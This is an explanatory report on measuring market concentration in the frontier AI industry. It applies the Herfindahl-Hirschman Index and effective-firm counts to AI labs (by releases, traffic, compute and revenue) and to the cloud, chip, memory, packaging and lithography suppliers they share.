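# Measuring effective concentration in frontier AI when competing labs share suppliers and investors

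## The AI supply chain and the standard index of concentration

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies or divisions of companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms hold most of it, and they usually measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which US antitrust agencies use to screen mergers. Effective concentration is a broader idea that concerns how few independent decision-makers and sources of supply an industry depends on, after accounting for the suppliers, owners and contracts its competitors share.

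In AI, concentration can differ greatly between labs and their suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration at each stage of the industry, took usage figures for July 2026 from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models. About a dozen companies shared the traffic, and the largest had 19 percent. OpenRouter is a single platform whose customers may not resemble AI users at large, but few people would call those shares a monopoly. Yet one company, TSMC of Taiwan, does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into working AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. It is therefore hard to say how concentrated the industry is, because many competing labs depend on one or two suppliers.

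### From the model back to the machines

A firm is upstream of another if it supplies an input the other needs, and the buyer is downstream. An AI lab is near the downstream end of a long supply chain. It trains a model by adjusting the model's internal numbers using vast amounts of data, then runs the finished model to answer users. Both jobs take thousands of chips working in parallel.

Those chips sit in data centres, which power, cool and connect them. Some labs run their own data centres, but most have rented from cloud providers, the largest of which are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The owners of the largest data centres, called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, also lists smaller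 firms that rent out computing only for AI, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda.

Data centre operators buy their chips from designers, who mostly leave the manufacturing to others. Nvidia leads by a wide margin, partly because developers have built so much of their work on its CUDA software, and AMD is its most direct rival. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips, mainly for their own data centres, and Huawei designs chips in China. All of these designers need specialised software, mainly from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, to draw and test their circuits.

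A chip factory, or foundry, manufactures the chip from the design. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, followed by Samsung and Intel. The processor then needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one working chip, although Samsung and Intel have been adding capacity.

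Foundries in turn depend on lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern onto the silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines, but theirs aren't precise enough for AI chips. Electricity and refined minerals such as gallium are further upstream, and nearly all gallium comes from China.

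A chokepoint is a step in this chain that one or very few firms or states control and that has no ready substitute. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is the clearest example.

Some companies operate at several steps of the AI supply chain. TSMC makes and packages chips, and Samsung makes memory and runs foundries. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) profiled 25 leading companies in the chain and examined the 300 pairs they form. Alphabet, Google's parent, appeared at the frontier of chip design, cloud computing and model development. Google therefore competes with labs that may also be renting its computers. Adding up the firms at each step would count such companies two or three times and make the chain look more varied than it is.

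### The index and the effective number

To compute the HHI, one takes each firm's market share in percent, squares it and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms far more weight than small ones, whereas a simple count would weight them equally. A firm with 70 percent of the market adds 4,900 points, while a firm with 10 percent adds 100.

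A market of four equal firms has an HHI of 2,500, because each firm's 25 percent share contributes 625 points. If the shares are instead 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the HHI is 4,900 + 100 + 100 + 100, or 5,200. The number of firms is the same, so the increase comes entirely from the inequality of their shares. For any number of firms n, the HHI equals 10,000/n plus the sum of the squared gaps between each firm's share and the average share. A count of firms captures only the first term. In this example, the average share is 25 percent, and the gaps are 45 percentage points for the large firm and 15 for each small one. Their squares add up to 2,700, which is the difference between the two scores.

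Because HHI scores are hard to picture, many economists prefer to convert them back into a number of firms. Since n equal firms score 10,000/n, dividing 10,000 by any HHI gives the number of equal firms that would produce that score, called the effective number. Akimitsu traces this reading to a 1969 proposal by the economist M. A. Adelman. The effective number is 4 for the four equal firms and 10,000/5,200, or about 1.9, for the lopsided market, so by this measure the lopsided market is slightly more concentrated than one with two equal firms. In a milder example from the Department of Justice's web page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent give 2,600 points, which converts to about 3.8 effective firms.

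Market trackers often name only the leading firms and group the rest as "other", so the analyst has to decide how to treat that group. Akimitsu includes it in the market total but adds no squared share for it, as if it consisted of countless tiny firms. The resulting score is a lower bound. If the unnamed firms hold 12 percent of the market, the score is too low by at most 144 points, the figure if they were all one company, and that seldom changes the conclusion. If they hold 40 percent, the score could be too low by as much as 1,600 points, which is nearly enough to move a market from the bottom of the regulators' scale to the top.

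That scale comes from the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. Under *Guideline 1*, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 points. The agencies consider a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points moderately concentrated. If a merger leaves a market above 1,800 points and adds more than 100, the agencies presume that it harms competition, though the companies may try to prove otherwise. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so the threshold for high concentration falls between five and six equal competitors.

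The agencies first set this threshold at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the FTC announced that the 2023 guidelines remained in effect. The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026), a practitioners' guide dated July 2026, describes both agencies as still using them while leaving later revision open. The agencies also apply them to AI, according to Michael Franchak, an FTC lawyer quoted in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (Brown, 2026).

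For most of the AI supply chain, though, 1,800 is only a reference point, with no legal force, because the presumption applies only when two companies propose to merge. Aguirre found that firms in the chain had gained their large shares mainly by growing, and less through acquisitions. ASML, for example, did not become the only seller of its machines through a merger.

The meaning of a concentration score also depends on how the analyst defines the market. A definition that is too broad hides a real bottleneck by including products that nobody could use as substitutes. Akimitsu argues that the AI supply chain avoids the long-running dispute over market definition because each layer is a single production step with few or no substitutes. This is convincing for extreme ultraviolet lithography. It is less convincing for AI processors, because Google's chips are an alternative to Nvidia's for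 a lab that can run its models on them, but may not be for a lab that has written all its code for CUDA.

### When competitors are not independent

People who read the HHI as a measure of competition assume, usually without saying so, that each share belongs to a firm that makes its own decisions. A merger illustrates the assumption. Two separate firms with shares a and b contribute a² + b² to the index. Once they merge, they contribute (a + b)², which is larger by 2ab. The index rises even if the products and factories are the same as the day before, because the merger has put, in the words of the guidelines, "two market participants under common control".

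The standard index therefore treats any two firms as either wholly separate or a single firm. If one of four equal labs bought another, the score would jump from 2,500 to 3,750 and the effective number would fall from 4 to 2.7. If it instead bought a third of the other lab's shares, signed it to a ten-year supply contract and took a seat on its board, the score would stay at 2,500. Such partial ties are common in AI and arise in three ways.

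Suppose the four equal labs all rent from one cloud company. The index is still 2,500 for the model market and is 10,000 for the cloud computing market, and both figures are correct. The labs may compete fiercely on price and research, but the cloud company's machines limit how large a model any of them can train. The cloud company could also use its control over computing to favor some labs, by refusing to supply their rivals or giving them worse terms. Economists call this foreclosure. A supplier has the strongest incentive to do this when it has its own lab.

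Competing labs can also have common ownership, which means that one investor holds stakes in two or more of them. An investor with 20 percent of each of two rival labs gains little when one takes a customer from the other, since each dollar of profit that moves between them costs the investor 20 cents at one lab and returns 20 cents at the other. Such an investor has less reason to want a price war than someone who owns a stake in only one lab. A cross-holding, where one competitor owns part of another, weakens rivalry in a similar way. A modified version of the HHI adds points for both.

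Contracts can give one firm some of the influence over another that ownership would. Jackson and Hogg describe a typical deal in which a hyperscaler invests billions of dollars in a lab and the lab agrees to train and run its models on the hyperscaler's machines. In November 2024, for example, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic named Amazon Web Services its primary training partner. Amazon also develops AI models, so it is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner and competitor. Further up the supply chain, ASML has taken a stake in the French lab Mistral, and Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave. Nvidia has also agreed to buy, through 2032, any computing capacity CoreWeave fails to sell, which gives CoreWeave good reason to stay on friendly terms with Nvidia whether or not Nvidia has voting rights in the company.

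These ties do not prove that the labs coordinate. A minority investor may have no say over prices, and a lab with a large cloud contract may have kept the right to buy elsewhere. An owner's financial interest (its share of a firm's profits) also differs from its control (its power over the firm's decisions), and press reports of a deal tend to give the sum invested but little detail about voting rights. But a plain HHI for labs leaves out all of these ties, and treating such closely linked companies as independent is a strong assumption.

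### Three meanings of concentration

People who worry about concentration in AI often have different problems in mind, and an industry can have one of these problems without having another.

The usual concern in antitrust is pricing power, since each seller has more room to charge above cost when there are few of them. The HHI is only a rough guide to pricing power, because a firm can also win a large share by being better than its rivals. Jackson and Hogg make that point about AI hardware, where high profits may at first be the reward for very expensive research.

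How much a supplier's price matters to buyers depends on its share of their costs. Akimitsu uses the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. If an input makes up 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip and its price triples, the chip costs about 0.2 percent more. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even an extreme increase in its price would hardly change what the chip costs.

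Having no gallium at all would have a noticeable effect, and the risk of one supplier failing is different from the risk of high prices. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu concludes that the threat from concentrated inputs is losing them, which is a sound argument for minerals but not for everything upstream of a lab. Chips and other hardware account for most of the full cost of running a model, so a dominant chip seller can hurt a lab through both price and supply.

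Akimitsu cites research on other industries by the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat, who found that when natural disasters struck suppliers, their customers also suffered large losses, especially when the input was specific and hard to replace. The HHI is a poor measure of the risk of losing supply. Three memory makers with all their factories in one earthquake zone would count as three firms in the index, but a single earthquake could stop them all. A market-wide score also doesn't show which labs depend on which supplier, or whether any of those labs has a second source.

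Another concern is power over what gets built, meaning the ability to decide which labs may train large models, on what terms and for what purposes. One company or government can hold this power even when prices are low and deliveries are punctual. The holder doesn't need a large market share. An investor with enough votes could have this power, and so could a state that licenses exports, which is how governments come to use chokepoints against one another. Akimitsu adds a political worry, drawn from the economist Luigi Zingales, that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek influence over government, which it can then use to protect its position. This argument concerns economies in general, and nobody has yet measured this feedback loop for AI.

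Market shares are mainly evidence about prices. Judging exposure to a failure requires knowing who buys from whom and how quickly they could switch. Judging power over what gets built requires reading the contracts and finding out who holds the votes.

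## Counting the labs: which firms and which shares

To compute an HHI for frontier labs, an analyst has to decide which labs to include, whether to count by lab, parent company or country, and what the shares should measure. Akimitsu gets an HHI of about 490 by counting the models each developer released in 2025, 1,149 by measuring traffic on OpenRouter in July 2026, and 5,539 by grouping released models by country. Those scores correspond to about 20, 9 and 2 effective competitors. All three calculations are correct, so the choice between them depends on what the analyst wants to know.

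### Releases, traffic and nationality

The release counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and the resources behind it. Its 2025 sample has 164 "frontier" models, which is a loose use of the term. Every release has the same weight, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with hundreds of millions of users, and a lab that releases ten middling models has ten times the share of a lab that releases one excellent model. The low score is therefore good evidence that many organisations can train a respectable model, but poor evidence about how customers or computers are divided among them.

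OpenRouter traffic does give more weight to the models people use, but it covers only people who have chosen a service for switching between models, and they probably compare prices more than most. The data exclude people using ChatGPT or the Gemini app and companies, such as banks, that buy directly from a lab. OpenAI's products alone have around a billion users. The mix of models on the platform also suggests that its customers are unusual. In Akimitsu's figures for July 2026, about 66 percent of activity went to Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose trained numbers (the weights) anyone can download and run, and 33 percent went to American developers. Since many of the missing customers use a single large lab, 1,149 is probably too low for AI use as a whole, though public data don't show by how much.

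Grouping the same traffic by country gives a score of 66² + 33², or 5,445, almost five times the score by company. The country score for releases, 5,539, is uncertain because it is based on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Those counts give a score of about 4,040, plus at most 107 points for all other countries, which is still well above the 2,977 Akimitsu reports for 2023.

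A country index is useful for assessing how many governments could restrict or direct the leading labs, but it is a bad guide to prices because labs in the same country compete with one another for customers.

### Shares of computing power

Computing power is the most useful basis for studying labs' dependence on shared suppliers, because it limits what a lab can build and is what labs buy from those suppliers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five labs at the end of December 2025. The estimates cover all the capacity, owned or rented, that each lab used for research, training and running its models.

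The unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. The unit measures peak capacity on paper and doesn't reflect how well a lab uses its chips.

| Lab | Median estimate (thousands of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Squared share |
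|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | 10.0% | 101 |

The squared shares add up to an HHI of about 2,219, or 4.5 effective labs. Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2024 give an HHI of about 2,195. The five labs' combined capacity roughly quadrupled in that year, but the index barely changed because the labs grew at similar rates.

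Labs rarely disclose how many chips they use, so Epoch AI infers the numbers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), with much better evidence for some labs than for others. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of total electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales in each period to work out which chips OpenAI was probably running, then converted the power into an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got a similar figure, 1.64 million.

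Epoch AI based its figure for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. A competitor might have reason to understate the number, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. It also assumed that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, but its power, according to the memo, was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

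At Google and Meta, the hard part is dividing the parent company's machines between the AI lab and everything else. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents and that 69 percent of them were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's models and research took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent of the running fleet. It says these percentages involve significant guesswork. Its assumption that Meta's lab gets about half of Meta's running chips is just as rough. Most of Meta's other running chips are used to select the posts and advertisements people see.

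SpaceXAI's figure is more certain because nearly all of its computers were in two data centres near Memphis, and SpaceX has published details about them. Epoch AI still gives two medians, 615,000 in its launch article and 635,000 in its documentation. Using the larger one would lower the HHI to 2,211.

For each lab, Epoch AI drew the uncertain inputs at random many times and reported the middle 90 percent of the results. The intervals are wide, but they affect the index fairly little. If the true figure for Google DeepMind, which has the widest interval, is at the top of its range, the HHI rises to 2,449. If it is at the bottom, the HHI stays at about 2,219, because OpenAI's share of the smaller total grows while DeepMind falls back toward the middle of the group.

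Within the intervals, the HHI is highest when DeepMind is at its maximum and the other four labs are at their minimums, which gives 2,808, or 3.6 effective labs. The lowest possible HHI is 2,061, or 4.9 effective labs. For either extreme to be true, Epoch AI would have to be badly wrong about several labs at once, and in a particular direction for each. The data can't show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power, but the HHI doesn't depend on which of them was ahead.

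### Where the list of labs ends

The choice of labs is a bigger problem than the estimates of their shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for five firms is always at least 2,000, so no data on these five labs could have put the market below the regulators' 1,800-point threshold for "highly concentrated." The result of 2,219 exceeds that threshold mostly because the list includes only five labs.

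Epoch AI doesn't claim that the list is complete. It explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that labs with fewer resources, such as the leading Chinese labs, also belong at the frontier if their models are globally competitive. It started with the largest American developers because it knows that industry better. All five labs are therefore American, and an index calculated by country from the same data would be 10,000.

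Suppose the missing labs hold a tenth of all labs' computing power. If they are all small, the HHI is 0.9² × 2,219, or 1,797, which is just under the threshold. If one lab holds that whole tenth, the HHI is 1,897. The table shows how other changes to the market would affect the HHI, using the same December 2025 medians.

| Definition of the market | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic only | 3,413 | 2.9 |
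| The five labs, with the whole running fleets of Google and Meta | 2,582 | 3.9 |
| The five labs | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| The five labs and a sixth the size of SpaceXAI | 1,916 | 5.2 |
| All AI computing in the world | at least 325 | at most 31 |

The three-lab version would suit someone who defines the frontier by the quality of the best models and thinks Meta and SpaceXAI have fallen behind. The whole-fleet version treats the parent company as the unit. There is a good argument for it, since Google's management could move machines from advertising to DeepMind, and Google's share would then be 39 percent. But this version counts some machines twice, because Google rents part of its fleet to Anthropic.

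The last row is too broad to be a market for frontier models. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the five labs' medians add up to 38 percent of that. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, generate images or run smaller models. Those machines matter because a new lab could rent them, but most of their current users don't compete with OpenAI.

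Epoch AI has not published a matching set of estimates for 2026, but partial evidence suggests Anthropic has been catching up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and found that its computing bill was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, even after its parent rented one of the Memphis sites to Anthropic.

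As a rough illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic both quadrupled their capacity during 2026 and the other three labs tripled theirs, the HHI would rise to 2,337. If Anthropic instead matched OpenAI's capacity, the HHI would be 2,387. Neither scenario would change the result much, so the December 2025 figure remains a reasonable baseline.

### Shares of revenue

Revenue is closest to what an antitrust agency would usually measure, and it makes the model market look far more concentrated. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI told investors that its revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If these two were the whole market, Anthropic's share would be 63 percent and the HHI would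 be about 5,336, equivalent to 1.9 effective labs.

But the two companies count sales differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. Raising OpenAI's quarterly revenue in the same proportion, to $14 billion, lowers Anthropic's share to 55 percent and the HHI to about 5,047.

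A full revenue index would need figures for the other labs, which are hard to separate from their parents' accounts. SpaceX's AI segment includes the social network X, and Google Cloud sells access to Gemini models alongside plain computer rental. The other sellers would need about 40 percent of all revenue to bring the index below 1,800, even if that revenue were spread across countless small firms. That share seems large, but it can't be ruled out without Google's numbers.

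Revenue shares have also changed quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two labs' combined annualized revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026, of which Anthropic had $9 billion. Anthropic's share of the pair rose from 30 percent to more than half in under a year, on either accounting method, while the two-firm HHI fell from about 5,800 to 5,336. A leader that can lose its place within months is less secure than those scores suggest.

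### Economies of scale and cheap rivals

Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue in *Concentrating intelligence* that the costs of building AI models push the market toward a small number of firms. The main reason is that training is a large fixed cost, which a lab pays before it serves any customers. If a model costs $1 billion to train, that comes to $100 per customer for a lab with 10 million customers and $10 for a lab with 100 million. The larger lab can charge less or spend the difference on a better model. One model can also write code, answer questions and translate, so a lab that already has a model can enter a new line of business cheaply.

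In the extreme case the result is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Korinek and Vipra also discuss the risk of tipping, where an early lead reinforces itself until one firm has most of the market.

Recent flows of money and computing power fit this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 percent of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Epoch AI estimates that the two labs had 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025. In its simple illustration, they start at 20 percent and their computing power grows a third faster than the world total, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. Growth that fast may well be unaffordable, since spending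 on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Strong evidence also supports the other side, some of it from the same research. Korinek and Vipra describe competition among the leading labs as fierce. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their work for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counts at least 14 companies near the frontier in October 2024. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online digest of the paper, highlights two findings that fit poorly with the paper's thesis. Labs were pricing close to cost, as firms do when they keep undercutting one another, and a company only 17 months old had reached the top.

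Open-weight models have since strengthened the case for competition. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it, which pushes the price down toward the cost of running it. A closed lab can then charge a premium only if its model is better, and that lead has been short. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026 on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, although Epoch AI later found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, such as Moonshot AI's low-priced Kimi K3. Axios describes their sudden popularity among American technology companies as a threat to the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

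Investors already worried about cheap rivals in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, but the revenue of both American labs has grown enormously since then. Many customers are evidently willing to pay a lot for a model that is a few months ahead. Cheap rivals are a good reason to doubt that only one or two labs will be able to make a capable model, but so far they have done much less to spread revenue across more labs. A company that switches to a free model also still needs chips to run it.

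## Measuring concentration in chips, memory, manufacturing and cloud

Every lab needs chips, and the supply of chips is far more concentrated than the supply of models. Akimitsu calculated an HHI for five steps in the chip supply chain.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
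| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The evidence behind these scores varies in quality, so Akimitsu gives every figure one of four confidence grades. A "measured" figure comes from an official statistic or a direct count. A "derived" figure is calculated from measured parts. A "modeled" figure is a documented estimate with stated assumptions. A "proxy" is a substitute with a known gap, such as cloud revenue used in place of installed computing power. Most of the chip figures come from market analysts, whose estimates change from quarter to quarter.

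Akimitsu's choice not to square the shares of unnamed firms hardly matters in packaging, where the score is 90 squared and a single firm with the other 10 percent would add only 100 points. It could matter more in cloud, where 37 percent of the market lies outside the top three. The top three would contribute 1,323 points even if they split their 63 percent equally, so all other firms contribute at most 87 of the 1,410 points. If those others included two firms with 14 percent each, the true score would be just over 1,800.

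The scores are lower bounds only if the named firms' shares are accurate. If a source overestimates the leader's share, the score can be much too high, because the index squares that share.

### Who owns AI computing

Cloud revenue is a weak guide to AI computing because companies also rent cloud computers to host websites and store files. Epoch AI more directly estimates who owns the AI chips. It divided total chip sales among buyers using analysts' estimates, the buyers' capital spending and Nvidia's statements to investors. Nvidia said, for example, that its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers brought in slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026.

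Epoch AI found that the five US hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, with around 5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 percent. It is probably the largest owner of Nvidia chips after the hyperscalers, and by one estimate it is bigger than the next 15 specialist AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined.

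These figures put limits on an HHI for owners. Google's 25 percent contributes 625 points. If the other four hyperscalers split their combined 46 percent equally, the five would score 1,154. The highest score that keeps Google in the lead is 1,691, with one company matching its 25 percent, another holding 21 percent and the last two holding nothing. The owners outside the top five are too small to add much. The true score is therefore probably not far from Akimitsu's 1,410 for cloud revenue, so the proxy gives a fair idea of the overall level.

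The proxy is less useful for identifying which firms a lab could rent from. Meta owns a large share of AI computing but doesn't run a major cloud business, so another lab can't count on renting its machines. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also keep some of their machines for their own use. A lab looking to rent a very large cluster therefore has fewer potential suppliers than either score suggests.

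Ownership is also becoming more concentrated, and the lower prices that the largest buyers pay could help this continue. Epoch AI cites a report that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than specialist clouds do. Epoch calculates that this gives hyperscalers about 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than a buyer paying the average market price.

The ownership estimates leave out the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft design, although Epoch AI believes both companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

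### Chips on sale and chips installed

Akimitsu reports that one firm, Nvidia, supplies about 86 percent of accelerators, the processors designed for AI work. Akimitsu gives no HHI for accelerators, but Nvidia's share alone would make it at least 7,396, or no more than 1.4 effective suppliers.

The 86 percent figure for Nvidia seems to conflict with the ownership data. Google owns roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) account for almost 4 million of them (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). TPUs therefore make up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power. That leaves about four-fifths for all other designers combined, so Nvidia's share can't be as high as 86 percent.

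The two figures probably count different chips. Nvidia makes its chips to sell, while Google has mostly kept TPUs in its own data centres, where they don't appear in figures for chip sales. Jackson and Hogg report a similar share for Nvidia, over 80 percent, but only of graphics processing units (GPUs) used in AI, which excludes TPUs. A share of 86 percent is plausible for chips sold but too high for chips installed. The HHI for installed computing power can't be much above 6,800, which is what it would be if Google had made a fifth of the total and one other company had made the rest.

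The right figure depends on who is using it. A lab filling its own data centre has to buy chips, and Nvidia is close to a monopoly in that market. Its gross margin of over 70 percent suggests that it can charge high prices as a result. A lab that rents from Google's cloud can use TPUs even if Google never sells one. The installed total is the right figure for someone estimating how much of the world's AI capacity depends on Nvidia's designs.

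The distinction between chips for sale and chips kept for in-house use may be weakening. In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs, planned to begin selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Once it does, TPUs will count as chips for sale, and Nvidia's share of that market could fall even if its output stays the same.

### Memory

HBM is the easiest layer to score because three companies supply essentially all of it, leaving no group of unnamed firms. Akimitsu's score of 4,174 matches the third-quarter 2025 shares that *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* (LaPedus) reports from Counterpoint Research, a market tracker. SamMobile (2026) and *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) report from newer data that Samsung has since gained ground.

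| Period | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| First quarter 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,246 | 2.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,913 | 2.6 |

The shares for the second quarter of 2026 add up to 101 percent because of rounding, so that score is slightly too high.

Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue. The investment firm Bernstein estimates from South Korean export statistics that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (Kwon 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will ship 41 percent of the world's HBM capacity in 2027 and SK Hynix 39 percent. If Micron supplies the rest, the HHI would be about 3,600.

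The leading firm can change within a year while the index barely moves. The index can't fall below 3,333 without a fourth supplier, however evenly three firms divide the market.

Memory is also the largest component cost in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US chip designers spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, of which $31.5 billion, or 60 percent, went on HBM. A 10 percent rise in HBM prices would add about 6 percent to the cost of components. Packaging has a higher HHI than memory, but it took only 16 percent of the spending, so the same price rise there would add 1.6 percent.

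### Factories, packaging and lithography

Akimitsu puts 92 percent of the most advanced chip production in Taiwan. This country share is useful for judging exposure to an earthquake or a blockade, but it doesn't show how many companies are involved. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of the world's most advanced manufacturing capacity. The HHI is then at least 7,225 and possibly above 9,000, which is equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.4 effective firms.

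TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99 percent of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. The company looks less dominant in the broader market for contract chip manufacturing, where Jackson and Hogg put its share above 60 percent, which gives a concentration score of at least 3,600. But that market includes older factories that can't make a modern AI processor.

The 90 percent figure for packaging is less certain. Akimitsu's source measured a process called CoWoS, in which the processor and its memory sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. CoWoS is TSMC's own technology, so TSMC will have almost all of any market defined as CoWoS. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecast that 28 percent of the world's capacity in 2026 would be "CoWoS-like". If that means similar processes at other companies, TSMC would have 72 percent and the HHI would be at least 5,184,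 equivalent to at most 1.9 effective firms. Packaging would still be highly concentrated, but some chip designers could use another supplier.

Lithography scores 10,000 by definition because its market has one product and one seller. The score for chip-design software depends more on which market-share estimate is used. Jackson and Hogg report only that the three leading firms have more than 60 percent of the market, whereas their share is 74 percent in Akimitsu's source. If their share were exactly 60 percent and their relative sizes were unchanged, the HHI would be about 1,330 instead of 2,030, below the regulators' threshold for high concentration.

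Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply toward the raw materials. That is true of the layers with a full index, but some of the others fit the pattern less well. Five firms supply 90 percent of the blank silicon discs, called wafers, on which factories print chips. If the five had equal shares, the HHI would be 1,620. Five firms also supply 70 percent of chip-factory equipment, which could score as low as 980. That category includes ASML, so a total for all equipment can hide a monopoly over one essential machine.

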